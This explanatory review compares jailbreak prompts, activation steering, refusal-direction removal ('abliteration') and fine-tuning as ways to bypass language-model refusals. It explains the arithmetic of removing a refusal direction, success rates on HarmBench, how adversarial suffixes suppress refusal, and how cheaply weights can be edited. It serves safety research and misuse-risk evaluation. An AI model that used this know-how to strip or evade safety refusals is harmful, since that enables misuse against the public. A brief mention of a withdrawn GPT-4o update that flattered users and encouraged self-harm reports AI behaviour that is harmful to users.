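# Model editing and activation steering compared with prompting for misuse of language models

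## Three ways to change what a model does, and how uplift is defined

A language model is a program that continues text. A chat model is a language model trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers also train chat models to refuse some requests, such as for help with building a weapon. Someone who wants that help anyway can reword the request. With more access, they can change the numbers that the model computes while it runs (activation steering) or the stored numbers from which it computes them (weight edits and fine-tuning). Research on misuse often compares steering, weight edits and fine-tuning with a plain request. How much they add beyond a well-written prompt is a separate question, and the answer affects how developers should test a model and how much danger the public release of its weights creates.

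### From text to the next token

A chat model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. A token's activation at a given layer is the list that represents it there. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as a running sum, in which each layer reads the current activations and adds its own contribution. Part of that contribution comes from a component called attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next one.

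Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, write one step of this as

r_i = F(r_<i, s_i; Θ)

where s_i is the token at position i, r_i is its activation, r_<i stands for the activations of the tokens before it, and Θ is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has fixed. Prompting changes s, steering changes r, and weight edits and fine-tuning change Θ.

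Refusal training comes late in a model's development. The main training, on an enormous body of text, has already happened by then, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in that earlier stage and that developers find it hard to take out afterwards. Refusal training mostly adds a habit. Arditi and colleagues observed that each model opens its refusals with a small set of stock phrases, so the chance of a refusal is largely visible in the probabilities for the first token of the reply. If the knowledge is still there behind the habit, removing the habit may expose it. (Unlearning is a different kind of training, which aims at the knowledge itself.)

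### What each method changes, and who can use it

Prompting means changing only the text that goes into the model. A jailbreak prompt is text written, or found by automated search, to get past a model's refusals.

Activation steering changes a model's activations at run time without changing its weights. It either adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations or removes a component they already contain. Researchers commonly obtain a steering vector by comparing a model's activations on two contrasting kinds of text, such as truthful and deceptive statements. A refusal direction is a direction in activation space whose presence makes a chat model refuse.

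A weight edit is a targeted change to a model's weight matrices, calculated directly rather than learned through ordinary training. It may alter a few matrices or many. The edit that Arditi and colleagues used against refusal alters every matrix that adds to the running sum of activations. Refusal removal is the use of steering or a weight edit to stop a model from refusing, and hobbyists often call the weight-edit version abliteration. Fine-tuning is further training of the weights on examples. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

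*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods as ways of adapting a model for any purpose, good or bad. Prompting needs almost no resources, but its results vary with the phrasing and with the order of any examples in the prompt. Full fine-tuning is usually reliable on the task it targets, but it needs a lot of resources, is hard to undo and can make the model worse at other things. Steering needs no retraining, and the original behaviour returns when the steering stops. The paper's ratings are based on a reading of the literature and do not account for differences in performance, so they do not show which method gets the best performance from a model.

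The methods also need different levels of access to the model. White-box access means being able to read or change a model's activations or weights, and most users of commercial chatbots do not have it.

| Access | What the user can change | What the provider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat | The prompt | Filters, monitoring, accounts, withdrawal of the model |
| Fine-tuning service | The prompt, and the weights indirectly, through training examples | The same, plus checks on the training examples |
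| Downloaded weights | Prompt, activations and weights | Nothing after the download |

The bottom row describes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Casper and colleagues note that anyone running a copy can switch off the filters that came with it. They use "tampering" for fine-tuning, steering, editing and similar interventions. Here it means any change to activations or weights by someone other than the developer.

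The method in the middle row can be used on closed models as well as open ones. A fine-tuning service lets a customer upload examples while the provider trains and hosts the altered model, so the customer never has access to the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warns that such services can still override a hosted model's safeguards.

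Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers, by what they can do with it. Ordinary users change no weights and rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can run LoRA and model-editing software on a single machine. Professional teams can manage full fine-tuning and build systems around the model. Well-resourced actors have money, proprietary data and computing power comparable to a developer's. People in one tier can use work done in another. For example, a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download.

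### Steering with two numbers

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model represents each request as an activation (a, b) and has a refusal direction r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The reading, 0.6a + 0.8b, measures how strongly the activation points in that direction. The model refuses whenever the reading is above 1.

A harmless request produces the activation (1.6, −1.2). Its reading is 1.6 × 0.6 − 1.2 × 0.8 = 0, and the model answers. Now add the steering vector (1.8, 2.4), which is three times the refusal direction. The activation becomes (3.4, 1.2), the reading rises to 3, and the model refuses a request that it had no reason to refuse. The general formula is

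x′ = x + λv

where x is the activation, v the steering vector and λ a number that sets the strength. Arditi and colleagues did this to real models. One of them, Google's Gemma 7B, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous.

Removal works the other way. A harmful request produces (2, 1), with a reading of 2, and the model refuses. Multiply the refusal direction by that reading to get (1.2, 1.6), and subtract it from the activation. The result is (0.8, −0.6), whose reading is 0. The formula is

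x′ = x − (r · x) r

where r · x is the reading. The part of the activation at right angles to the refusal direction is the same before and after, so in the toy model everything else about the request survives. Real models may not separate so cleanly. Arditi and colleagues caution that the directions they call refusal directions could instead represent something like "harm" or "danger".

Removing the refusal component at run time can have exactly the same effect as editing the weights, because an activation is a sum of contributions from different layers. Suppose the (2, 1) above came from two layers, one contributing (1, 2) and the other (1, −1). Removing the refusal component from each contribution gives (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.12, −0.84), which add up to (0.8, −0.6), the same answer as before. Each contribution is the product of a weight matrix and its input, so an editor can remove the component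 from the matrix once instead of from every output. If nothing that feeds the sum can add a refusal component, the sum never has one. Arditi and colleagues prove this equivalence for removal across the whole model, so their success rates for the run-time version also hold for the edited weights.

The proof does not cover steering methods that adjust the steering to each input, because subtracting one fixed direction from the weights cannot reproduce them. However, *WAQS* (2026) contains a derivation showing that at least one such method can also be built into the weights. Even when steering and editing have the same effect, run-time steering needs software that intervenes as the model runs, while an edited model is an ordinary file that other people can copy and use.

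### Comparative uplift

In AI safety, uplift usually means the help that a model gives to a person. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's definition of an uplift study: a controlled trial that compares a group with access to the model against a group without it. That design measures the value of having the model at all. To measure the value of tampering, both sides need the model:

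comparative uplift = S(tampering) − S(best prompting)

S is the share of a fixed set of tasks that an attacker completes. The two attackers have the same tasks, skill and budget of time, money and computing power, but one may change only the text. The result can be negative, for instance if an edit damages the model.

This is a narrow version of what policy researchers call marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines marginal risk as the additional risk that open models create relative to existing technologies, closed models or another relevant reference point. Six of the seven misuse analyses the paper assessed were incomplete by its standard. The paper also warns against assuming that a closed model is a safe baseline, since a hosted service's safeguards can fail too.

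The choice of baseline can determine whether a weight edit shows any gain. Arditi and colleagues tested their edit on Qwen 7B, a chat model from Alibaba, with 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They compared it with other attacks on the same model, counting a success when a classifier judged that the reply had got past refusal. The edit succeeded 79.2% of the time and plain requests 7.0%, a gain of 72 points. The gain falls to 51 points against a set of handwritten jailbreak prompts (28.4%) and to 21 points against an automated method that needs only text access to the model (58.0%). It disappears against a method that searches for a special string of characters for each request separately (79.5%).

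A plain request is the wrong baseline because no determined attacker would stop there, and using it credits the edit with everything a jailbreak prompt could have done. The string search in the last comparison is a form of prompting, but it uses the model's weights to find its text, so a user of a hosted chatbot could not run it directly. It also has to be repeated for every request. An attacker on a small budget might not be able to run it for a long list of tasks, and for that attacker the edit would compare better with prompting than the percentages suggest. Comparative uplift therefore depends on the attacker and their budget, and one number per model will not capture it.

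### Compliance and competence

All of those percentages measure compliance, which is whether the model attempts a request instead of refusing. Competence means that the attempt is correct and useful.

In an invented example, an attacker gives a model 100 tasks. The original model refuses 60, attempts 40 and solves 30. After a weight edit, it refuses 5, attempts 95 and solves 36. Refusals have fallen by 55, but the attacker has only six more solved tasks, and the success rate among attempted tasks has dropped from 75% to 38%. The original model may have mostly refused tasks it couldn't have solved anyway, or the edit may have unlocked a good number of solutions and broken some that used to work. The totals are consistent with both explanations, so a researcher would have to compare the two versions task by task to distinguish them. If the original model would have solved 35 of the tasks with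 a good jailbreak prompt, the comparative uplift is one task in 100.

Real studies run into the same problem. Arditi and colleagues scored each reply twice, once by searching for stock refusal phrases and once with a classifier that looked for harmful content, because the two scores often disagree. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, an edited version of Meta's Llama 3 70B did not refuse, but it explained that the Earth is round. An edited Qwen 72B opened with a refusal and then outlined what the user had asked for. A phrase search misjudges both replies. *Centered Ablation* (2026) states that measures based on refusals or keywords are known to overstate success. The content classifier is an improvement, but it does not check whether the harmful answer would work.

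### Gains that a success rate leaves out

An attacker may have reasons to tamper with a model even when comparative uplift is close to zero. Some jailbreak methods need new work for each request, whereas plain requests are enough once refusal has been removed. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of removing it from a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5, which the attacker pays once. An edit also spares the attacker from rewording a jailbreak that depends on exact wording and may fail on the next request. Steering can be less reliable, however. The studies that *Centered Ablation* cites found that its effects vary widely across inputs and behaviours.

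An attacker who runs their own copy of a model also has no provider overseeing them. The company behind a hosted model can watch for misuse, close accounts and repair the model. Casper and colleagues recall that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after outside testers found it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because attackers would still have the copies they had downloaded.

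These last two gains come from having the weights. Someone who downloads a model and only prompts it escapes monitoring just as completely and keeps the model just as long, so neither gain counts as a benefit of steering or editing. An edit does add a version of the model that its maker can share. An ordinary user who writes poor jailbreak prompts and could not have made the edit might gain a great deal from that version, while the expert who made it gained almost nothing.

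Downloaded weights also have drawbacks for an attacker. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates that risk among well-resourced actors. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. An attacker may therefore have to choose between editing a weaker model and prompting a stronger one, and a comparison within a single model leaves out that choice.

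## Removing refusal compared with jailbreak prompts

The edit tested on Qwen 7B depends on knowing the model's refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found it by averaging. They ran each of 13 open-weight chat models on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, took the mean activation for each set, and subtracted one from the other:

r = m_harmful − m_harmless

Suppose that in the earlier two-number model, harmful requests average (2.2, 0.4) and harmless ones (1.6, −0.4). The difference is (0.6, 0.8), the same refusal direction as before. The average readings are 1.64 for harmful requests and 0.64 for harmless ones, on either side of 1, the toy model's threshold for refusing.

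So far this is only a correlation. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in subject and wording as well as in whether the model refuses them, and a difference between averages could reflect any of these. To find out whether the direction controls refusal, the researchers had to change it and see whether the model's refusals changed.

### Two causal tests

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. The first test removed the component along the direction r from their activations, after which they mostly stopped refusing and began to give unsafe answers. This is evidence that the direction is necessary for refusal.

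The second test used 100 harmless requests, which the models normally accept. Adding the direction made the models start refusing. This is evidence that the direction is sufficient to cause refusal, because the requests gave the models no reason to refuse.

The tests provide stronger evidence together than separately. A direction required for understanding requests in general might pass the first test, because a model that can't understand requests doesn't refuse them, but adding more of that direction would be unlikely to produce fluent refusals. The results also held for models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and two different kinds of safety training.

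Arditi and colleagues averaged activations at different points in a model to get many candidate refusal directions, then kept the one that worked best on a separate set of requests with little effect on other behaviour. They call the result an existence proof. This kind of search can show that one good direction exists, but not how many there are.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* that a reading of zero need not mean "no refusal", although removal assumes it does. On their account, controlling refusal requires a reference point as well as a direction. In the toy model, a typical harmless request reads 0.64, so removal, which sets every reading to zero, pushes every request below the level of an ordinary harmless one. This seems to do little damage in most models. In one model with a different, recurrent architecture, however, plain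 removal produced strings of nonsense, while resetting the reading to the harmless average produced coherent text.

### The edit and prompt attacks on six models

Arditi and colleagues compared the edit with prompt attacks on six of their models. The table gives the percentage of the 159 HarmBench requests on which each method succeeded. "Automated rewriting" is the method from the earlier comparison that needs only text access. "Best string search" is the most successful of several methods that search for a string of characters that gets past refusal. The system prompt is text that the model receives before the user's message. Every column except the last uses the model's default system prompt.

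| Model | Plain request | Handwritten jailbreaks | Automated rewriting | Best string search | Edit | Edit, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 34.5 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 15.0 | 28.0 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 36.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 28.4 | 58.0 | 79.5 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 31.5 | 51.5 | 83.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
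| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 42.2 | 54.5 | 36.6 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

With the system prompt in place, the edit succeeded less often than the best string search on all three Llama 2 models, by 12, 21 and 32 percentage points. On Qwen 7B and 14B, the two were within a point of each other. That difference is too small to be meaningful with 159 requests, because random variation in which requests were chosen could move a success rate near 80% by about 6 points either way. On Qwen 72B, the edit beat the best prompt attack by 23.5 points, but the only string search reported for that model used a string carried over from other models. A search run on Qwen 72B itself might have matched the edit.

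The edit beat automated rewriting by 21 to 33 points on the Qwen models and by 15 points on Llama 2 7B, but did worse than rewriting on the two larger Llama 2 models. This comparison is the relevant one for someone choosing between prompting a hosted model and editing a downloaded copy of it. For someone who already has the weights, the relevant comparison is between the edit and the string search.

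The last column, which gives results without the system prompt, seems to reverse the Llama 2 results. The edit's success rate rises from 22.6% to 79.9% on the 7B model, from 6.9% to 61.0% on the 13B and from 4.4% to 62.9% on the 70B. The Qwen figures change by 10 points or less, and not all in the same direction. Arditi and colleagues reasonably argue that an attacker with the weights would leave the system prompt out.

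However, leaving out the system prompt changes only the text and doesn't require editing the model. The published comparison drops the system prompt only for the edit in the last column, so the prompt attacks were tested under harder conditions. The difference between 79.9 and 34.5 is therefore not a fair measure of the edit's advantage on Llama 2 7B, since the string search might also have done much better without the system prompt. For the Llama 2 models, the edit's comparative uplift is negative with the system prompt and has not been measured without it.

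It is not clear why the system prompt matters so much. Llama 2's contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggested that the wording does not fully explain the difference. The result also casts some doubt on the claim that the direction is necessary for refusal. The edited Llama 2 70B could not represent the refusal direction, yet with its usual system prompt it still failed to give the attacker what they wanted more than 95% of the time. Some of those failures may have been harmless answers rather than refusals, but if many were refusals, the model could refuse without the direction.

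### What an adversarial suffix does inside the model

An adversarial suffix is a string that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request to keep the model from refusing, and it usually looks like gibberish. Arditi and colleagues tested one that worked on Qwen 1.8B, using 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They ran each request as written, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length to control for the effect of adding any text at all.

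They then measured how closely the activation at the end of the prompt aligned with the refusal direction. The alignment was strong for the plain requests and stayed strong with a random suffix, but with the adversarial suffix it dropped to about the level of harmless requests.

The researchers traced part of the cause to the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally drew on the harmful request, but when the adversarial suffix was present they drew on the suffix instead, and their contribution shrank. The suffix therefore kept the refusal component from building up, while the edit prevents the model from writing that component at all. Later layers receive similar input in both cases, at least along this one direction.

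If a jailbreak and an edit remove the same component, an attacker whose jailbreak already works should gain little by adding the edit. Apart from saving effort, the edit would help only on requests where the jailbreak fails. The near-ties on Qwen 7B and 14B fit this. The Llama 2 results fit less well because the string search beat the edit, so the search must have done more than remove that component. Such searches typically push the model to begin its reply with agreement, which may partly explain the difference. The evidence for a shared mechanism is also limited, since it comes from one suffix on one small model.

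### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal has no single direction. Rather than averaging activations, they searched for directions that did three things: stop refusals when removed, cause refusals when added, and leave harmless answers alone when removed. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole regions of such directions. A region has the form

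r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ zero or more

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another. Mathematicians call this shape a cone. Every model had refusal cones with up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone did worse as the number of dimensions grew.

The directions in a cone could still all reflect one mechanism. Two directions at right angles do not interfere with each other in a single activation, but later layers can mix them, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction weakened another at right angles to it. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either one left the other just as strongly present in every layer they examined. Several directions came close enough to this standard to count. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them at once raised the success rate step by step, and removing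 four or more raised it above the rate for the averaged direction. Removing several averaged directions, taken from different layers, gave no such improvement. This difference is good evidence of separate mechanisms, although the researchers trained all the directions on the same target replies, some of which they had generated using the averaged direction.

Prompts can also suppress at least one of these mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues trained suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions, and the suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing that direction did. Because the suffixes were trained for this purpose, the result does not show that ordinary jailbreaks work the same way.

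In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) studied how many directions an attacker has to control, rather than how many exist. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both induce and suppress a behaviour, with little improvement from adding more. Replies also had to be coherent, so breaking the model did not count as a success. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B.

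One direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and different ways of finding it worked about equally well. But when the models were told to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, even five directions did not control refusal reliably. The models are small and each setting had only 50 requests, but the pattern was the same in both. This result also removes much of the apparent conflict with the cone results, because a model can have several directions that each control safety refusals, and an attacker may need only one of them.

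In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of declined request, including crimes, hate speech, questions too incomplete to answer, and requests that treat the model as a person. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0, so the directions were clearly distinct.

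Adding the different directions had almost the same effect, though. In all three models tested, nearly every direction pushed refusal of harmful requests close to 100% and also increased refusal of harmless ones. The refusals differed in style. One direction made the model say it was not human, and another made it say it did not understand. Joad and colleagues broke the activations down into simpler features and found a core shared by all the refusal types, plus a larger set tied to particular styles or subjects.

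Their removal results are harder to interpret. The text reports that removing a direction derived from safety requests makes safety refusals collapse, but in the pooled results, removing it led models to answer only 2% to 14% of the harmful requests they had refused, depending on the model. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 types led them to answer 70% to 87%, which supports the idea of a shared core. The figures for the single-type directions are weak evidence because they are hard to reconcile with the paper's own description and with the earlier results of Arditi's group.

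### Refusal and the recognition of harm

A refusal direction might actually represent harmfulness rather than refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by examining cases where models wrongly accept harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. In three chat models, the activations at the end of the user's request mostly grouped these cases by whether the request was harmful. Slightly later, after the formatting markers that follow the request, the activations grouped them by whether the model would refuse.

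In a further test, Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room, and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the right answer is no. Adding the harmfulness direction made the models more likely to answer yes. When the refusal direction was added instead, they still answered no, even though the same direction makes them refuse when they are given the request alone. This suggests that the two directions represent different things.

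When Zhao and colleagues left out the formatting markers, refusal of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2 7B, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 7B. Like dropping the system prompt, this changes only the text. But a hosted service normally adds the markers itself, so this is another gain from running one's own copy of the model, even without editing it.

Zhao and colleagues also report that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changes that representation. This may resolve a disagreement that Arditi and colleagues noted with earlier work by Zou and colleagues, who found that adversarial suffixes did not much change a model's representation of harmfulness. Both groups could be right if a suffix suppresses refusal but leaves that representation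 in place. A model with its refusals removed would then still carry a signal of harmfulness that a safeguard could detect.

### How researchers decide whether a model refused

Every percentage above depends on how each reply was labeled, usually automatically, as a refusal or a harmful answer. Besides phrase searches, researchers use classifiers such as WildGuard, an open model trained to label refusals and harmful content, and larger language models as judges, sometimes fine-tuned for the task.

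To check such a method, researchers compare its labels with human ones and report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of replies on which the two sets of labels agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. If a method and a human each label half the replies as refusals, the agreement expected by chance is 50%. If they agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

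*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a study that measured how well phrase matching (kappa 0.37), WildGuard (0.61) and fine-tuned judges (about 0.81) agreed with human labels. If refusals and answers were evenly split, they would agree with the human on roughly 69, 81 and 91 of every 100 replies, respectively.

Editing a model seems to make phrase matching less trustworthy. In Young's data, the kappa between phrase matching and WildGuard was 0.73 for unedited models and 0.40 for edited ones in the main study. One reason is that edited models often answer a request and then add a warning, which a phrase search over the whole reply counts as a refusal. Searching only the beginning of each reply made the average refusal rates nearly equal, but for individual edited models the two methods still differed by an average of 7 points, in either direction. Without human labels for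 these replies, nobody can tell which method was more accurate. Kappa also tends to fall when nearly all the labels are the same, as they are for a model that rarely refuses.

In the main study, WildGuard was used to identify refusals among the edited models' replies. A separate classifier labeled only 75% of the remaining replies as harmful.

The studies of refusal's geometry used different scoring methods. Zhao and colleagues searched for phrases, Joad and colleagues used WildGuard, Wollschläger and colleagues scored jailbreaks with a fine-tuned judge, and Wang and colleagues used a general language model. Percentages can be compared within a study, but a gap of several points between two studies could come from the scoring.

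### Whether newer models resist the edit

The models in the HarmBench comparison are several generations old. The developer of one removal method claims that edits based on a refusal direction increasingly fail on recent models. Young tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer open-weight releases. An automated search found several direction-based edits for each model, using the same budget and the same limit on how far an edit could change the model's answers to harmless requests. WildGuard scored the replies to 972 harmful requests that the search had not used.

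| Release pair | Refusal before editing, older → newer | Newer minus older, after direction-based edits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8% → 89.9% | +10.7 points |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% → 89.3% | +4.7 points |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2% → 84.1% | +36.9 points |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7% → 73.6% | −1.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1% → 88.5% | +17.3 points |

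The last column averages the results for three or four kinds of direction-based edit, and a positive number means that the newer model still refused more after the edits. With an edit that does not rely on a refusal direction, the difference ranged from 26 points less refusal in the newer model to 34 points more, and the pairs ranked in a different order.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how much they would change if the same experiment were run again. The search makes some random choices that depend on a starting number called a seed. Young repeated all ten edits of the smallest pair with a second seed. The refusal rate changed significantly every time, by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. One apparent difference of 14.2 points between the older and newer model disappeared.

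Young estimated from these repeats that a single run has a standard deviation of 9.2 points. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 times larger, or about 13 points. A gap between an older and a newer model therefore has to exceed about 26 points, or two standard deviations, to be distinguishable from noise. Only 5 of the 16 individual comparisons in the four larger pairs did. The estimate comes from ten repeats on small models, three of which also differed in another setting, and the larger models had just one run each. Even so, it casts doubt on any study that reports a single edit per model and treats a gap of 10 points as a finding.

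The OLMo increase remains after averaging over several edits, which reduces the noise. Its 95% interval runs from 22 to 52 points, and it was the only increase or decrease that remained under both of the assumptions about noise that Young tried. The two OLMo models refused about equally often before editing, so a higher starting level doesn't explain the increase. The newer Qwen models already refused 13 and 16 points more than the older ones before editing, which may explain part of the Qwen increases. The Gemma increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. On the four public test sets, the newer Gemma retained 7 points less refusal than the older one.

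Young did not measure whether newer safety training spreads refusal over more directions, which is one possible explanation for the OLMo result. A change in architecture can also weaken an edit, and later layers may compensate for what it removed. Some training methods are designed to preserve refusal after its direction is removed.

The comparison used only plain requests, so it measures how much refusal remains in current models after an edit, but not whether a good jailbreak prompt would have left more. The amounts also depend on the study's limited search for edits. Young tested eight edited models that others had already published, and four refused less than the study's best edit of the same model. For Olmo-3.1-32B, which had looked the most resistant, the published version refused 0.7% of the harmful requests, compared with 10.8% for the study's best edit. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figures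 were 1.4% and 14.0%.

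## Whether a prompt can reach the states that steering produces

Comparisons of steering with prompting are limited because researchers can only test the prompts they have, and a better one might always exist. Mishra and colleagues tried to get around this with a proof that, almost surely, no prompt can put an unmodified model into the same internal state as a steered one. The proof holds up fairly well, but it concerns the model's internal states rather than its output, which is what matters to someone misusing it.

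### Why a shifted activation matches no prompt

A model has a finite vocabulary and reads a limited number of tokens at once, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. Even without a length limit, the prompts would be countable, meaning they could be numbered one by one. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position. Activation space is continuous, so prompts can produce almost none of the points in it.

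Suppose a model has only three possible prompts, whose activations are the single numbers 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Steering adds a random amount, drawn from the continuous range between 0 and 1. The result can equal another prompt's activation only if the amount is 0.3, 0.4 or 0.7, and the chance of drawing one of these three values is zero. The chance is still zero for any countable number of prompts. "Almost surely" here means that exceptions exist but have probability zero.

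Real models are more complicated, because the activations depend on the weights and a steered activation also depends on the steered activations before it. Mishra and colleagues build on Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, who proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. Both proofs look at a squared distance as the weights vary. For steering it is

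g(Θ) = ‖r′ − r̃‖²

where r̃ is the steered activation on one prompt, r′ is the ordinary activation on another, and Θ is the weights. Given the usual components of a language model, g is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its Taylor series. A function like this is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. To rule out "zero everywhere", it is enough to find one choice of weights for which the two activations differ. Random starting weights then miss the remaining set with probability one, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a finite amount of training does not move them onto it.

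Mishra and colleagues prove three theorems of this kind. The first covers steering vectors drawn at random, as in the example with three prompts. The second covers vectors made by subtracting the average activation of one group of prompts from that of another, which is how researchers usually obtain a refusal direction. It requires at least two prompts in each group, because with one in each, steering can exactly reproduce a real prompt's activation. For example, if the groups contain only the prompts at 0.5 and 0.2, the vector is 0.3, and adding it to 0.2 gives 0.5. In the third, an adversary chooses the vector to force a match at one token. The steered and ordinary activations then almost surely differ at the next token, so no prompt can match the steered activations through a whole reply.

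The theorem about averages also assumes that the prompts in a group never all have the same token at the same position. Mishra and colleagues consider this realistic, but chat software puts the same formatting markers at the start of every request. They use the assumption only to construct a case where the activations differ, so another construction could probably avoid it. A more important limit is that the theorems cover only steering that adds one fixed vector. They do not cover removing a refusal component, which subtracts a different amount from each activation. A similar argument seems likely to work there, since an ordinary prompt could match the steered activations only if its own refusal component were exactly zero.

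The theorems also assume exact activations, but computers round them. Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activation. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no matches at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number of matches at 4 bits. Mishra and colleagues repeated their own experiments on a Llama model compressed to 4 bits, and the results followed the same pattern as before.

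### The search for a matching prompt

Those experiments used three small open-weight chat models: Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. Mishra and colleagues steered the models away from refusal on ten harmful requests, and toward an "evil" persona on ten open questions, such as how to get ahead in a career.

The first experiment was an attempt to turn activations back into text. An activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the method can work from left to right. It tries every token in the vocabulary in the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. The method recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations on all three models, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. The distance to the nearest candidate was about 0 for ordinary activations and far above 0 for steered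 ones.

The researchers then accepted the nearest token at each position anyway. This usually reproduced the original prompt exactly, and the model responded as it would without steering. In one request for a hacking program, only a formatting marker changed, and the model refused the request. Stronger steering did not bring the activations closer to those of a different prompt.

This search covers only prompts of the same length as the original, so it would miss a long preamble that changes how the model behaves. To test that possibility, Mishra and colleagues put between 1 and 64 examples in front of each harmful request, each pairing another harmful request with the steered model's answer. They compared the resulting activations with the steered ones over the same request and reply. On the Llama model, the closest match came with no examples, and the distance grew with the number of examples.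 The trend was flatter on the other two models, but their activations also did not come close to matching the steered ones.

With 32 to 64 examples, the Llama model began to stop refusing some requests, even as its activations moved further from the steered ones. Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that examples and steering overcome refusal in different ways. However, the successes may be overstated, because they were identified by the absence of refusal phrases. In one case, when asked for a program to break into a secure network, the model with 64 examples instead described a social media program to promote a secure network.

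Other searches also failed. An automated prompt optimizer wrote instructions telling the larger Llama 3.1 8B not to refuse, but the model still refused. Trained inputs that need not correspond to real words did not reproduce the steered replies either, though the theorems do not cover such inputs.

### Different states, same answer

In one of their smaller experiments, Mishra and colleagues gave the Llama model a steered reply and told it to copy the text. It did so word for word, but its activations still did not match the steered ones. The user gains nothing from this, having supplied the text. But the experiment is the most useful one for judging the conclusion, because it shows that a model can produce identical output from different internal states.

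The result by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that different activations often lead to the same output. If two different prompts almost never share an activation, then "List three rivers in France" and "Name three rivers in France" almost certainly put a model in different states, yet it may well give the same answer to both. The model turns each activation into probabilities for a finite set of tokens, so a region of activations can lead to the same choice. Requiring identical activations is therefore too strict a test of whether two inputs have the same effect, even when both are ordinary prompts.

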